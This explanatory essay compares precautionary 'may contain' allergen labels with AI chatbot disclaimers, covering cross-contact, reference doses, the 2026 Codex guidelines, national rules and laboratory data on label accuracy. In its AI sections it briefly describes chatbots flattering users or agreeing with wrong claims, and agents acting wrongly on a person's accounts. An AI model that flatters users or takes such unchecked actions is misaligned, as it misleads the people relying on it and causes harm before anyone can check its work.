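# "May contain" allergen labels as a precedent for AI risk disclaimers, and whether such warnings change behaviour

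## What a "may contain" label and an AI disclaimer warn about

Food packets and AI chatbots both carry short warnings about faults that their makers know about but have not managed to remove. The parent of a child with a peanut allergy checks a packet of biscuits and finds no peanut among the ingredients, but reads "may contain peanut" below them. Another person asks a chatbot whether a new medicine is safe to take with an old one, and sees a line below the answer saying that the system can make mistakes. The biscuits may contain no peanut and the answer may be correct, but neither reader can tell by looking. The parent can put the biscuits back and the other reader can ring a pharmacist, or they can ignore the warnings.

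A "may contain" statement on a food packet is a precautionary allergen label (PAL). The disclaimer under a chatbot's answer is a general warning, meaning a fixed notice that appears whatever the answer. PALs are much older. *Precautionary labelling of foods for allergen content* (Allen, Turner and colleagues, 2014) cites a count of them that Britain's Food Standards Agency commissioned in 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. Since then, researchers have tested the food in laboratories and questioned the people who buy it. That research makes PALs an attractive precedent for AI policy, provided the two warnings are about the same kind of thing.

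### Cross-contact, and why cleaning leaves traces

In a food allergy, the immune system reacts to a protein that is harmless to most people. About 4.3 percent of the world's population has one, according to *Codex adopts new guidance on "may contain" allergen labels* (2026), a press release from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). FAO and the World Health Organization set international food standards through a joint body, Codex Alimentarius, whose *Code of Practice on Food Allergen Management for Food Business Operators* (2020) gives the fullest account of how allergens get into the wrong food. Reactions caused by the antibody immunoglobulin E typically begin within minutes, or an hour or two at most. They can be limited to hives and an itching mouth, or progress to breathing difficulty, a fall in blood pressure and death. Allen and colleagues report that the dose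 that triggers a reaction can differ ten-thousandfold or more between allergic people, so a crumb that one person eats without noticeable symptoms can make another ill.

Cross-contact is the unintended transfer of an allergen into a food that does not have it as an ingredient. It happens because factories commonly process several allergens on the same equipment. A separate line for each allergen would be ideal, but Codex Alimentarius notes that this is not feasible everywhere and suggests scheduling production instead, for example by making plain biscuits first and peanut biscuits last, then cleaning the equipment thoroughly.

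Peanut protein can remain on an uncleaned table for months, but it wipes off easily. In *Persistence of peanut allergen on a table surface*, researchers smeared a teaspoon of peanut butter over a square foot of table and detected Ara h 1, one of the peanut's allergenic proteins, in every sample they took over 110 days. After they cleaned the table with a commercial wipe, they detected none.

PALs are needed largely because production lines are hard to clean. Crumbs, seeds and bits of nut lodge in crevices, cracked seals and the dead ends of pipes, and workers cannot take every machine apart. Heat that kills bacteria generally leaves allergens intact. A high-pressure hose can turn residue into a mist, and compressed air can blow it from one area to another.

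Chocolate is a particularly bad case because makers avoid wet cleaning for fear of *Salmonella* and of spoiling the product, as *Peanut and hazelnut occurrence as allergens in foodstuffs with precautionary allergen labeling*, a study of foods on sale in Canada, explains. Dry cleaning removes only some of the residue. *Process Technologies for Disinfection of Food-Contact Surfaces in the Dry Food Industry* reports that in dry-food plants generally, brushing, scraping and vacuuming loosen caked-on residue but are not effective against allergens. Some plants push salt, sugar or the next product through the machinery to carry the residue out, then test what emerges first where they can. A negative result still leaves some doubt, because every test has a lower limit of detection, and a kit for casein, one of the proteins in milk, is the wrong test if the stray protein is whey.

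The transfer can also happen far up the supply chain. Around the new year of 2011, at least six people with peanut allergies in different parts of Australia had significant reactions to seafood products. According to Allen and colleagues, the peanut probably came from the crumb coating, which a company in Beijing supplied and which contained soy flour from a third party. One of the firms behind the flour had apparently changed its production line and let in peanut flour, which cleaning at the seafood factory could not have removed.

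Residual risk is the risk that remains after a maker has applied its safeguards. Remington, Voogt and colleagues use the term this way in *A-Cross* (2015), which describes a model for predicting how much allergen carries over between batches of dry powder. FAO applies it to a nut-free chocolate bar made on the same line as nut bars. A maker that skips the cleaning and prints "may contain" is instead warning about a risk it chose to leave in place, and Allen and colleagues suspected in 2014 that some makers did this. The guidelines that Codex adopted in July 2026 reserve the label for risk that remains after proper controls.

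### The faults that remain in an AI system

The same definition applies to AI. A company can ground its chatbot's answers in verified documents, or have a person review some answers before they are sent. A review of experiments on how people handle wrong AI answers, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), classes both as measures that improve the information before it reaches the user. A disclaimer comes after these measures and does not make the answer more accurate, just as a PAL does not remove peanut from biscuits.

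Three faults count as residual risk here. The most familiar is the false answer, or hallucination. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations and references to nonexistent studies as examples, and warns that the chatbot can sound confident when it is wrong. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* makes the same admission about Claude and tells users to scrutinise any high-stakes advice. According to OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*, errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are very specific, or when the answer depends on recent events. A question about two particular medicines, one of them new, fits this description. The guide adds that errors occur even when the chatbot supplies sources.

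Readers usually can't tell from an AI's answer alone whether it is wrong. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, found that Claude can state incorrect information confidently, with no sign that it needs checking.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong. Suppose the person with the medicines had written "these two are fine together, aren't they?" and the chatbot had agreed. The answer would again be false, but the reader was hoping for it and would probably be less inclined to doubt it. Flattery can also do harm without a false statement that the reader could check, as when a chatbot praises a bad business plan.

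The remaining fault is harmful action by agents, which are systems that use a person's accounts to send messages, buy things or change files. An agent that cancels the wrong appointment has already done the harm by the time anyone reads about it, so a notice advising people to check helps only if the agent stops and asks before acting.

The two companies' help pages and most of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues review deal only with false answers. Evidence about warnings of false answers may not apply to warnings about flattery, and it applies least to agents, which may not give an answer to check.

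### Ingredient declarations and AI-origin labels

A PAL is often printed next to an ingredient declaration, and the two are easy to confuse. The declaration names what the maker deliberately put in the food. By 2014 most developed countries required one for the common allergens, while the vast majority of countries had no law on PALs, as Allen and colleagues found. "Contains milk" is true of every packet in the batch, whereas "may contain milk" means that some packets could contain milk and others not. If a declaration is wrong, the maker has made a mistake and Codex Alimentarius expects the maker to relabel, destroy or recall the food, whereas a food with a PAL has left the factory as its maker intended.

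National rules do not always distinguish between the certain and possible presence of an allergen. Allen and colleagues record that Argentina prohibited PALs and let manufacturers use "contains" for possible cross-contact as well as for allergens known to be present.

Some AI labels only identify a text or picture as machine-made. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as Blanchard and colleagues summarise it, requires that users be informed and that AI-generated content be identifiable. Such an origin label is more like an ingredient declaration than a PAL, because it describes how the content was made and leaves open whether anything is wrong with it. The person with the medicine question already knows that a chatbot wrote the answer, but not how likely the answer is to be false, and an origin label would be identical on a true answer and a false one. Studies of whether people trust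 a news story less when it carries an "AI-generated" tag therefore address a different question.

### From the warning to a changed outcome

A warning that works does so through a series of steps in the person who sees it. In *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) model these steps as attention, comprehension, beliefs, motivation and compliance, and stress that the process can stop at any stage. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, and verifying it successfully, a distinction that matters more for AI than for factory signs. Together, the two accounts give six steps.

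| Step | Parent with the biscuits | Person with the medicine question |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the words on the packet | Sees the line under the answer |
| Understanding | Takes them to mean that traces of peanut could be in this food | Takes it to mean that a confident answer can be false |
| Doubting | Thinks this packet could harm the child | Thinks this answer could be wrong |
| Checking | Asks the maker how it runs its line | Looks the medicines up, or asks a pharmacist |
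| Checking successfully | Gets a reply that holds for this packet | Finds the error, if there is one |
| Acting differently | Leaves the biscuits on the shelf | Does not take the two together |

Most parents in a shop will skip from doubt to a decision because they cannot test a biscuit. Heeding a warning, which means acting as it advises, therefore comes at a different step in each column. A parent who heeds a precautionary allergen label (PAL) does not buy the food, so the child is safe from that packet. A chatbot user who heeds "check important info" has only reached the fourth step, checking the answer. The check may miss the error, or the user may find it and take the medicines anyway.

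A warning's effect at one step is weak evidence of its effect at the next. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and others in which a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims they saw. The warning would have appeared to work if the experiment had measured only scepticism.

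*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) combines 243 measured effects from 66 articles on many kinds of warning labels. It expresses each effect as a correlation, where 0 means that the label made no difference and larger values mean a stronger effect. Labels meant to make people use less of a product or give it up had a correlation of 0.22 with judgment and 0.18 with behaviour. Labels about using a product safely had almost the same correlation with judgment, 0.21, but about twice the correlation with behaviour, 0.39. Measuring only judgment would have missed this difference. These are averages over many studies and do not track the same people from judgment to behaviour, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a change in judgment predicts a change in behaviour.

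Nearly every experiment in Blanchard and colleagues' review measures reliance, meaning whether the AI's answer affected the person's decision, and few measure doubt or checking directly. So lower reliance doesn't show that readers checked the answer. They may have checked it and found an error, or they may equally have rejected it without checking.

A warning can change behaviour without improving it. A person who rejects every chatbot answer avoids over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong or unhelpful, but also rejects the correct answers. A better goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it helps and rejecting it when it does not. Similarly, FAO notes that some allergic shoppers avoid foods that are safe for them.

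### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts establish what a maker must print, what it may print, and what it risks in court, but not whether anyone reads the words.

Laboratory tests measure how much allergen is in a packet, which helps show whether its warning was warranted. Most of the tests that Allen and colleagues collected did not examine variation within or between batches, so a clean result for one packet is limited evidence about the next. The AI equivalent is to test the model on its own, which may not predict well what happens when a person uses it. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial by Bean and others with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. The models, which newer ones have since replaced, identified the relevant conditions 94.9 percent of the time when the researchers tested them alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent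 of cases, no better than a control group using its usual resources.

Surveys suit the early steps, such as finding out what shoppers think "may contain" means or whether chatbot users believe the disclaimer. They are less reliable on behaviour, because people misremember and like to look careful. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of success. In an experiment on choosing a car, participants were happier with an AI search tool even when their decisions with it were less accurate.

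Randomised trials assign people by chance to see a warning or not, so a difference between the groups is evidence that the warning caused it. The finding applies only to the step the experimenters measured, in the setting they built. For example, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) recorded whether medical students changed a diagnosis.

Usage records, such as chatbot logs, show what people do when no experimenter is watching, and can cover months. They usually lack a comparison group that never saw the warning. They also omit what people do off screen. If someone asks a chatbot about a medicine, then closes the chat and calls a pharmacist, the log looks the same as if that person had believed the answer.

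## When the rules let or make a food maker print "may contain"

A biscuit maker that puts peanut in its dough must declare it on the packet in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the peanut comes from crumbs left on the production line, the maker can generally decide for itself whether to warn. *Too high, too low* (Turner, 2022) describes the same distinction in most countries.

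Since January 2026, the Netherlands has allowed "may contain" on most food only if the maker finds that the allergen could exceed a set amount, and in July Codex adopted international guidelines based on the same idea. A threshold gives the warning a fixed meaning, so a warning tied to one is a better model for AI disclaimers than a phrase that each maker uses as it likes.

### Compulsory for ingredients, voluntary for traces

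American labels must declare nine major allergens: milk, eggs, fish, crustacean shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat, soybeans and sesame (Allergy Notes, *FDA aims to standardize "may contain" warnings and threshold labels*, 2026). No regulation sets out when to use a PAL. *"May Contain" Allergen Statements* (Soon and Manning, 2017), a review of PAL rules and their costs, reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advised makers to keep PALs truthful and not to use them in place of good manufacturing practice. The agency held a public meeting on allergen thresholds in February 2026 and took comments until 19 May. It stressed that it had not yet set or endorsed any thresholds (Allergen Bureau, *FDA signals move toward risk‑based allergen thresholds*, 2026). The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, asks in its comment, *Virtual public meeting and listening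 session on food allergen thresholds*, for regulations that define the permitted statements and require a risk assessment behind each.

The EU's list has 14 allergens, including celery, mustard and lupin. Article 36 of its 2011 regulation on food information sets only general conditions for voluntary warnings about traces. The warnings must not mislead or confuse, and they must be based on scientific data where appropriate. The article also empowers the European Commission to write detailed rules on precautionary allergen labels, but the Commission has not yet done so. It plans to adopt them in the last quarter of 2027, according to *EU to harmonise "May Contain" allergen labels*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird.

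No EU rule requires PALs as such, but a maker that sells biscuits containing a dangerous amount of stray peanut without a warning can still break the law. General food law forbids the sale of unsafe food, and inspectors consider the information on the label when they judge safety, according to the notes to the Dutch Ministry of Public Health, Welfare and Sport's *Policy Rule on Precautionary Labelling*. Since 2021, EU hygiene rules have also required businesses to prevent or minimise cross-contact.

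The United Kingdom kept the EU's list of allergens when it left the EU. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) advises makers to use a PAL where they cannot avoid or sufficiently control the risk of cross-contact, but makers decide whether to print one. The country was still exploring options for a stricter system in August 2026, according to *Codex Adopts New Guidance for "May Contains" Labelling* (2026), an article from the Kerry Health and Nutrition Institute, a food company's research institute.

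Canada has no specific regulation on PALs either, but it is stricter with makers. *A Survey of Allergic Consumers and Allergists on Precautionary Allergen Labelling* (Graham, Waserman and colleagues, 2025) reports that if the way a firm makes a food puts allergic people at risk through cross-contact, the firm must either warn them or change the process. The Food and Drugs Act forbids false or misleading warnings. Health officials recommend a single wording, "May contain" followed by the common name of the allergen, because phrases such as "manufactured in the same facility" may not accurately reflect the hazard.

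Soon and Manning classed PALs in Australia and New Zealand as voluntary and unregulated. Industry has its own scheme, Voluntary Incidental Trace Allergen Labelling (VITAL), which the Allergen Bureau developed. A maker using VITAL estimates how much of each allergen could be in a serving and compares it with a reference dose, the amount per eating occasion above which the scheme calls for a warning. Scientists, doctors and risk managers have recommended the doses since 2011, according to the Allergen Bureau's *VITAL 4.0 Summary and FAQ* (2024).

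The meaning of a VITAL label depends on the edition the maker used. The table *Reference Doses per Allergen* lists the reference dose for peanut as 0.2 mg of protein in VITAL 3.0 and 2 mg in VITAL 4.0. A serving of biscuits with 1 mg of stray peanut protein would have needed a warning under the earlier edition but would not need one now.

### A threshold in the Netherlands and a ban in Japan

The Dutch authorities acted because PALs had spread to foods where they made little sense. Shoppers could find "may contain nuts" on a head of lettuce, according to *New allergen labeling policy for pre-packaged foods*, an article by the Dutch law firm Ploum. The government published its final policy, *Beleidsregel allergenenetikettering uit voorzorg* (2025), in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

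A Dutch maker must now carry out a risk assessment and may print a PAL only if the result exceeds a reference dose in the policy's annex. The label can say either "may contain" the allergen or "not suitable for" people allergic to it. According to the ministry's explanatory notes, the maker needs evidence that cross-contact can really happen, that the amount exceeds the dose, and that it took preventive measures before using a label.

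The policy tells inspectors how to apply existing EU law. They can treat a food as unsafe if its maker wrongly leaves out a PAL, and they can treat a label as misleading if the maker prints one without grounds, which gives the maker a legal reason to remove an unnecessary warning. Small producers who sell directly to customers or local shops may warn whenever cross-contact is possible in practice, without having to show that it exceeds the dose. "May contain peanut" can therefore mean something different on a village baker's biscuits than on a factory's.

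Soon and Manning reported in 2017 that Japan, by contrast, had banned "may contain" because its health ministry feared that some makers would use official recognition of the phrase to escape product liability. Makers could still state facts about production, such as that the same plant also makes products containing the allergen. Officials monitored labelling against a limit of 10 mg of allergen protein per kilogram of food, regardless of portion size.

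### How experts derive a reference dose

Reference doses come from oral food challenges, in which doctors give an allergic person increasing amounts of a food under supervision until they see an objective reaction, such as a rash. Researchers pool the doses at which many people reacted and fit a curve that estimates the share of the allergic population that would react at each dose. The eliciting dose known as ED05 is the amount at which they predict that 5 percent of people with the allergy would have an objective reaction. ED01 is the smaller amount at which they predict that 1 percent would.

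FAO and WHO asked a committee of experts to turn these curves into thresholds for the Codex guidelines. The committee's summary, FAO/WHO (2021), identifies two papers from 2020 as its best source of data. Their lead authors, Benjamin Remington and Geert Houben, also sat on the committee. The committee rounded most ED05 values down to one significant figure, grouped foods with similar values, and rounded down again where necessary, so the final doses are slightly cautious.

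The committee set a dose of 2 mg of protein for peanut and egg. It later settled on the same dose for milk and sesame (Food Safety News, 2023). The dose is 1 mg for walnut, cashew and almond, 3 mg for hazelnut, 5 mg for fish and 200 mg for crustaceans. The crustacean dose is a hundred times the peanut dose because people with a crustacean allergy generally need far more protein to react.

### Why ED05, and the risk it leaves

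The committee considered the stricter ED01, which would have protected more people, but concluded that it would not materially improve public health. In the challenge data, symptoms at doses up to ED05 were mild or moderate. A separate analysis of clinical data found that up to 5 percent of reactions at either dose qualified as anaphylaxis, a serious allergic reaction that can affect breathing or blood pressure, but none was severe by the World Allergy Organization's definition. The committee found no deaths at or below either dose.

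For peanut, Graham and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.3 anaphylactic events per 1,000 exposures at ED05. If 1,000 people with a peanut allergy each ate that dose, about 50 would react, by definition, and two or three of those would have anaphylaxis, which agrees with the committee's figure of up to 5 percent of reactions. At ED01, about ten would react, and if the same share of reactions were anaphylactic, there would likely be at most one case of anaphylaxis per 2,000 people. The stricter dose would thus prevent roughly 40 reactions and two cases of anaphylaxis per 1,000 people who ate the full amount.

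The size of that difference depends on how often people eat the full amount without a warning. The FSA (2025) argues in a paper for its board that this is rare. Most products should contain no stray allergen or much less than ED05, and the occasional contaminated item would cause a reaction only if someone sensitive enough ate it. This argument holds only if makers keep cleaning as thoroughly as before. A factory that treated 2 mg as an acceptable amount to leave in its food would expose far more people to that dose, and the FSA warns businesses against using ED05 as a target.

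A stricter threshold also has drawbacks. Makers would have to label more foods, leaving allergic people with less choice. For some allergens, no effective test can measure contamination at ED01, so makers and inspectors could not tell whether a warning was justified. The Netherlands had used ED01 since 2016 and gave it up partly because it restricted choice. The Dutch ministry concedes that the new dose will by definition cause more reactions, but says patient organisations find this acceptable.

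Allergists disagree about whether makers should omit PALs when cross-contact is below ED05, a level unlikely to affect the vast majority of patients. When Graham and colleagues asked 63 Canadian allergists, 58 percent said makers should, 23 percent said they should not and the rest were unsure. Some pointed out that the most sensitive patients have the most to gain from strict labelling. The FSA says no practical threshold would protect this group. Allergy charities told the agency that some people with severe or multiple allergies would distrust any PAL system, even one using ED01. Many of them may already cook for themselves or buy "free from" products, but the absence of a PAL still does not establish that a food is safe for those at greatest risk.

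### From a dose to an action level

A reference dose is an amount of protein that a person swallows, while a laboratory measures how much protein a kilogram of food contains. To compare the two, the maker has to assume how much of the food people eat at once. Hirst (2026), in training slides for the food industry, gives the formula:

action level (mg/kg) = reference dose (mg) ÷ portion size (kg)

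For a 50 g portion of biscuits and the peanut dose of 2 mg, the action level is 2 mg ÷ 0.05 kg = 40 mg/kg. If people eat 100 g at a time, the level falls to 20 mg/kg, because the same 2 mg is spread through twice as much food. The table gives action levels in mg/kg for three reference doses, including the 4 mg that experts have since set for gluten.

| Amount eaten at once | Walnut (1 mg) | Peanut (2 mg) | Gluten (4 mg) |
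|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 50 g | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 g | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 200 g | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 500 g | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Japan's flat limit of 10 mg/kg equals the FAO/WHO peanut action level for a 200 g serving. It is stricter than the FAO/WHO level for a small chocolate and more lenient for a large ready meal.

The portion size a maker assumes can matter as much as the reference dose, because an unrealistically small portion weakens the protection even if the dose stays the same. Suppose a maker assumes that people eat 25 g of its biscuits. With a reference dose of 2 mg of peanut protein, the action level is 80 mg/kg. If the maker finds that the biscuits could contain 75 mg/kg, it prints no "may contain" warning. Someone who eats 25 g would then swallow just under 2 mg, but someone who finishes a 100 g packet would swallow 7.5 mg, nearly four times the reference dose.

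### The Codex guidelines of July 2026

The Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted its guidelines on precautionary allergen labels on 7 July 2026, as an annex to its general standard for labelling packaged food (Henderson, 2026, *Codex Adopts Internationally Harmonized Precautionary Allergen Labeling at CAC49*). Work on them began in 2019.

Under the guidelines, a maker first controls cross-contact, for example through cleaning and scheduling, and then assesses any that remains. The Kerry Health and Nutrition Institute describes this as a qualitative assessment, which the maker can supplement with a quantitative one. A biscuit maker might first work out whether peanut from another product could reach its biscuits, and then estimate how much.

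Finally, the maker compares the result with the action level, which is 40 mg/kg for the 50 g portion. If the biscuits could contain 60 mg/kg of peanut protein despite proper controls, a PAL is appropriate. At 40 mg/kg or less, the maker should leave the PAL off. A packet without a PAL can therefore contain some peanut. At 30 mg/kg, for example, a 50 g portion has 1.5 mg of peanut protein, which could still cause a reaction in a small share of allergic people.

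The guidelines are voluntary, so countries can ignore them or set other thresholds. But the FSA explains that they still carry some legal weight, because the World Trade Organization treats Codex texts as a reference in trade disputes. If a country adopted the stricter ED01 and another government complained that this put its exporters at a disadvantage, the country would need evidence to justify its rule. FSA staff still recommended that the United Kingdom support ED05, because they believed the UK could tighten its rules later if experience showed a need.

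#### Gluten

Gluten had to be considered separately because coeliac disease, an immune disease of the gut, differs from an ordinary food allergy. People with it react to gluten from wheat, barley and rye, and the damage can build up over time. Experts meeting in Rome recommended replacing the reference dose of 5 mg for wheat with one of 4 mg for gluten, according to the Allergen Bureau's *A new reference dose for 'may contain' gluten labels*. Secord, Geller and Van Overveld, who represent coeliac patient organisations, welcomed the change because "may contain wheat" labels had been based on data about wheat allergy.

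The new reference dose is not always consistent with the older "gluten free" label, which Codex allows on foods with up to 20 mg of gluten per kilogram, whatever the portion. The two limits are equal only for a 200 g portion. A 400 g ready meal with 15 mg/kg of gluten qualifies as gluten free, but it delivers 6 mg, which exceeds the reference dose. A 10 g biscuit with 300 mg/kg contains far too much gluten for the label but would still need no PAL.

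The Australian Food and Grocery Council (2026), an industry body, argued during the drafting that a food needing a PAL for gluten should not also claim to be gluten free, since the two together would confuse people. The FSA was concerned that a PAL on a food within the gluten-free limit would needlessly narrow the already limited choice of people with coeliac disease. Both concerns are reasonable, and no label wording can satisfy both while only one of the two limits depends on portion size. The labelling committee has asked the Codex committee responsible for the gluten-free standard to check that the standard is consistent with the new guidelines, according to Leprêtre (2026).

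#### Objections to the guidelines

The International Union of Food Science and Technology (IUFoST, 2026) objected that the draft set out when makers should not warn but did not require them to warn when they found a risk. This is a serious gap, because a rule that permits a PAL only above an action level of 40 mg/kg does not by itself require one on biscuits that their maker assesses at 60 mg/kg. EFA, a European federation of patient groups, also asked Codex to make PALs mandatory where there is reliable evidence of stray allergen.

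Accounts of the adopted text differ. The Kerry institute writes that makers shall use a PAL "only" above the action level, while Secord and colleagues write that a maker "should" use one when it cannot bring gluten down to that level. The guidelines are voluntary on either reading, so any duty to warn has to come from national law. In the Netherlands, it comes from the ban on unsafe food.

Other delegates worried about whether makers and regulators could carry out the assessments. Henderson (2026) reports in *Codex Moves to Adopt Standardized Precautionary Allergen Labeling* that regional groups for Latin America, Africa, Europe and the Near East stressed the need for training. A Codex committee on testing confirmed that several methods can measure stray allergens, but the FAO/WHO experts had warned in 2021 of significant limits in how well these tests perform. If a test underestimates the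 allergen in chocolate, for example, a maker could follow every step and still omit a warning it should have printed.

### Why firms warn when they may not need to

Researchers interviewed 62 small and medium-sized food businesses about PALs for the FSA's *Precautionary Allergen Labelling Report and Non-Gluten Containing Ingredients Labelling Report* (2022). These firms typically did no formal risk analysis. They treated allergens as part of general hygiene and considered their usual routines adequate. They also had no common standard for when to use a PAL, and no easy, inexpensive way to measure whether a food exceeded a threshold. Such interviews can show firms' reasons, though not how common each reason is. Still, a small baker in this position cannot establish that a warning is unnecessary, and printing one is cheaper.

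Bird & Bird's lawyers observe that businesses also sometimes apply PALs broadly to reduce legal risk, even where they have not assessed the risk of cross-contact or it is minimal. A maker that omits a warning could face a recall or a lawsuit if someone has a reaction, while one that prints an unnecessary warning loses some allergic customers, who are a small share of the population. Soon and Manning add that some makers may print a PAL on a food with no risk because they expect shoppers to be confused if they cannot find one.

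In later discussions with the FSA, businesses said consumer safety was the main reason for their approach. Manufacturers also mentioned retailers' demands, and retailers mentioned protecting their brands. Allergy charities suspected that PALs might serve businesses more than allergic people. The FSA spoke to only a few organisations, and firms have a reason to emphasise safety to their regulator, so their answers do not rule out the legal motive.

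Uncertainty about suppliers also leads to extra warnings. If a miller warns that its flour may contain soy but gives no quantity, the biscuit maker cannot calculate how much could reach a biscuit, so the simplest course is to repeat the warning on its own packet. To calculate the amount, it has to get figures from every supplier and keep them up to date. The Dutch ministry lists both tasks among the main burdens of its policy. Removing an unjustified PAL also means changing labels, which the ministry estimates would cost a multinational €200,000 and a smaller firm €50,000.

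Thresholds address some of these causes better than others. They give makers a common standard and, where the law backs them, a penalty for unfounded warnings, but they do not make tests cheaper or suppliers better informed. They also may not reduce the number of PALs. Some of those the FSA consulted suggested that a clear standard could prompt firms that now print no warnings to start doing so, and that better information from suppliers could reveal risks that makers had missed. The agency is therefore uncertain about the overall effect on the choice of foods without a PAL.

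## Laboratory tests and patient records on how often the food warning is right

The risk an allergic shopper takes by ignoring "may contain peanut" depends on how often food with that warning actually contains peanut. Most of the evidence comes from years when nearly all makers decided for themselves whether to warn. Some researchers tested packets from shops, while others traced allergic reactions back to the food. A small recent trial gave foods with such warnings to allergic children.

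### Most labelled foods have no detectable allergen

In tests published in 2007, American researchers analysed 200 foods with a precautionary label for peanut. They detected peanut protein in 20 (10%), and 13 (6.5%) had more than 0.25 mg, which they regarded as clinically significant. The FAO/WHO reference dose is now 2 mg, eight times as much, so the share of foods that would justify a label today may be even smaller. The same team found that allergic shoppers heeded these labels less in 2006 than in 2003.

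Canadian tests a decade later gave similar results. For *Peanut and hazelnut occurrence as allergens in foodstuffs with precautionary allergen labeling*, Manny and colleagues bought food in Quebec City between 2018 and 2020, choosing categories with a history of allergen recalls. They found peanut in 31 of 628 samples with a peanut warning (5 percent) and hazelnut in 78 of 807 samples with a hazelnut or tree nut warning (10 percent). The hazelnut figure probably understates how often the warnings were right, because "may contain tree nuts" can refer to almonds or walnuts, which the researchers did not test for.

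The averages combine foods with very different rates. Tests found hazelnut in 62 of 148 labelled chocolate samples (42 percent) but in none of the labelled cookies, candies or snacks. All 62 chocolates came from Europe, where confectioners commonly use hazelnuts.

The amounts of allergen also varied. The worst peanut sample had 1.12 mg of peanut protein in a 40 g serving, enough to cause an objective reaction in up to 4 percent of people with a peanut allergy. That is below today's reference dose, so none of the 31 peanut samples would need a PAL under the Codex guidelines at that serving size. The worst hazelnut sample, a chocolate bar, had 86.7 mg in 40 g, enough to cause a reaction in up to 24 percent of people with a hazelnut allergy. Hazelnut made up about 1.45 percent of the bar, and Manny and colleagues argue that the maker should have treated it as an ingredient.

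These figures give a rough ceiling on the risk of ignoring the label. If a person with a peanut allergy picks one of the labelled samples at random, the chance that it has measurable peanut is 5 percent, and the chance of reacting to it if it does is at most 4 percent. Multiplying these gives a ceiling of 0.2 percent, or one reaction in 500 servings. The same calculation for hazelnut in labelled chocolate gives a ceiling of 10 percent. The true risks must be lower, since most positive samples had much less allergen than the worst one. But these are averages over all people with the allergy, and someone who reacts to a tenth of a milligram faces a far higher risk.

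Shoppers can't tell from the wording which packets are risky. The American researchers found that the form of the statement generally made no difference to whether they detected peanut, except in food that listed peanut as a minor ingredient, which is strictly a declaration and not a PAL. A British survey by the Food Standards Agency also found no link between the wording and the level of allergen. Some Canadian samples labelled "may contain traces", which sounds milder than "may contain", had up to 120 mg/kg of hazelnut protein.

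### How much a label raises the chance of contamination

A warning can be wrong most of the time and still be informative if the allergen is more common in food with the warning than in food without it. To check this, researchers have to test both kinds of food.

L. Ford of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York and colleagues tested for egg, milk and peanut in foods with and without advisory labels. They found the allergen in 5.3 percent of foods with a label and 1.9 percent of similar foods without one, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Products carrying “may contain” allergen labels often contaminated, finds study* (2010). For the British survey, the Food Standards Agency bought 508 products in 2012 and 2013, half of them with advisory labels, and tested them in duplicate.

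The agency published its results as percentages of all samples, labelled and unlabelled, which makes the labels look less accurate than they were. For example, *Anaphylaxis to packaged foods in Australasia*, by Zurzolo, Allen and colleagues, gives the British figure for milk in labelled products as 8.2 percent. That is the share of all 474 samples without milk as an ingredient that had both a label and detectable milk, or 39 samples. Another 77 had a label but no detectable milk, so milk was found in 39 of the 116 labelled samples, or 34 percent. The table gives British rates calculated this way. For the United States, it combines the counts in WholeFoods Magazine with the percentages in HealthDay.

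| Survey and allergen | Found in labelled food | Found in unlabelled food |
|---|---|---|
| US, egg | 1 of 57 (1.8%) | 3 of 117 (2.6%) |
| US, milk | 6 of 59 (10.2%) | 4 of 134 (3.0%) |
| US, peanut | 5 of 112 (4.5%) | 0 of 120 |
| UK, gluten | 33 of 130 (25%) | 18 of 412 (4.4%) |
| UK, milk | 39 of 116 (34%) | 10 of 358 (2.8%) |
| UK, hazelnut | 29 of 456 (6.4%) | 0 of 532 |
| UK, peanut | 2 of 432 (0.5%) | 0 of 518 |

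Adding up the American rows gives the overall effect of a label:

(12 ÷ 228) ÷ (7 ÷ 371) = 5.3% ÷ 1.9% ≈ 2.8

The allergen was nearly three times as common in food with the warning as in food without it, although the difference was only 3.4 percentage points. The ratio is also imprecise because it is based on 19 positive results. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.1, which would make the label almost worthless, to about 7.

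The British labels were more informative. Milk was about 12 times as common in samples with the warning as in samples without it, and gluten about six times as common. Egg was slightly rarer in the American food labelled for it, so those labels were no use to shoppers. But there were only four positive results in all, so the difference could easily be chance.

The type of food can be as informative as the label. Allen and colleagues describe a 2006 study that tested 544 biscuits and chocolates from ten European countries for peanut. *Food allergen detection by mass spectrometry* reports that a European study of these two foods found peanut in 43 percent of labelled chocolate and 25 percent of unlabelled chocolate, and in 25 percent of labelled biscuits and 11 percent of unlabelled ones. An unlabelled chocolate was as likely to contain peanut as a labelled biscuit. The size of the maker also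 mattered. Ford and colleagues found an allergen in 5.1 percent of foods from small companies and 0.75 percent of those from large ones.

The PAL therefore does carry information, but how much depends on the allergen, the food and the country. An allergic person might eat a labelled plain cookie but refuse a labelled chocolate bar. The laboratory results support that distinction, even though both packets have the same warning.

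### Why a missing label does not mean safe

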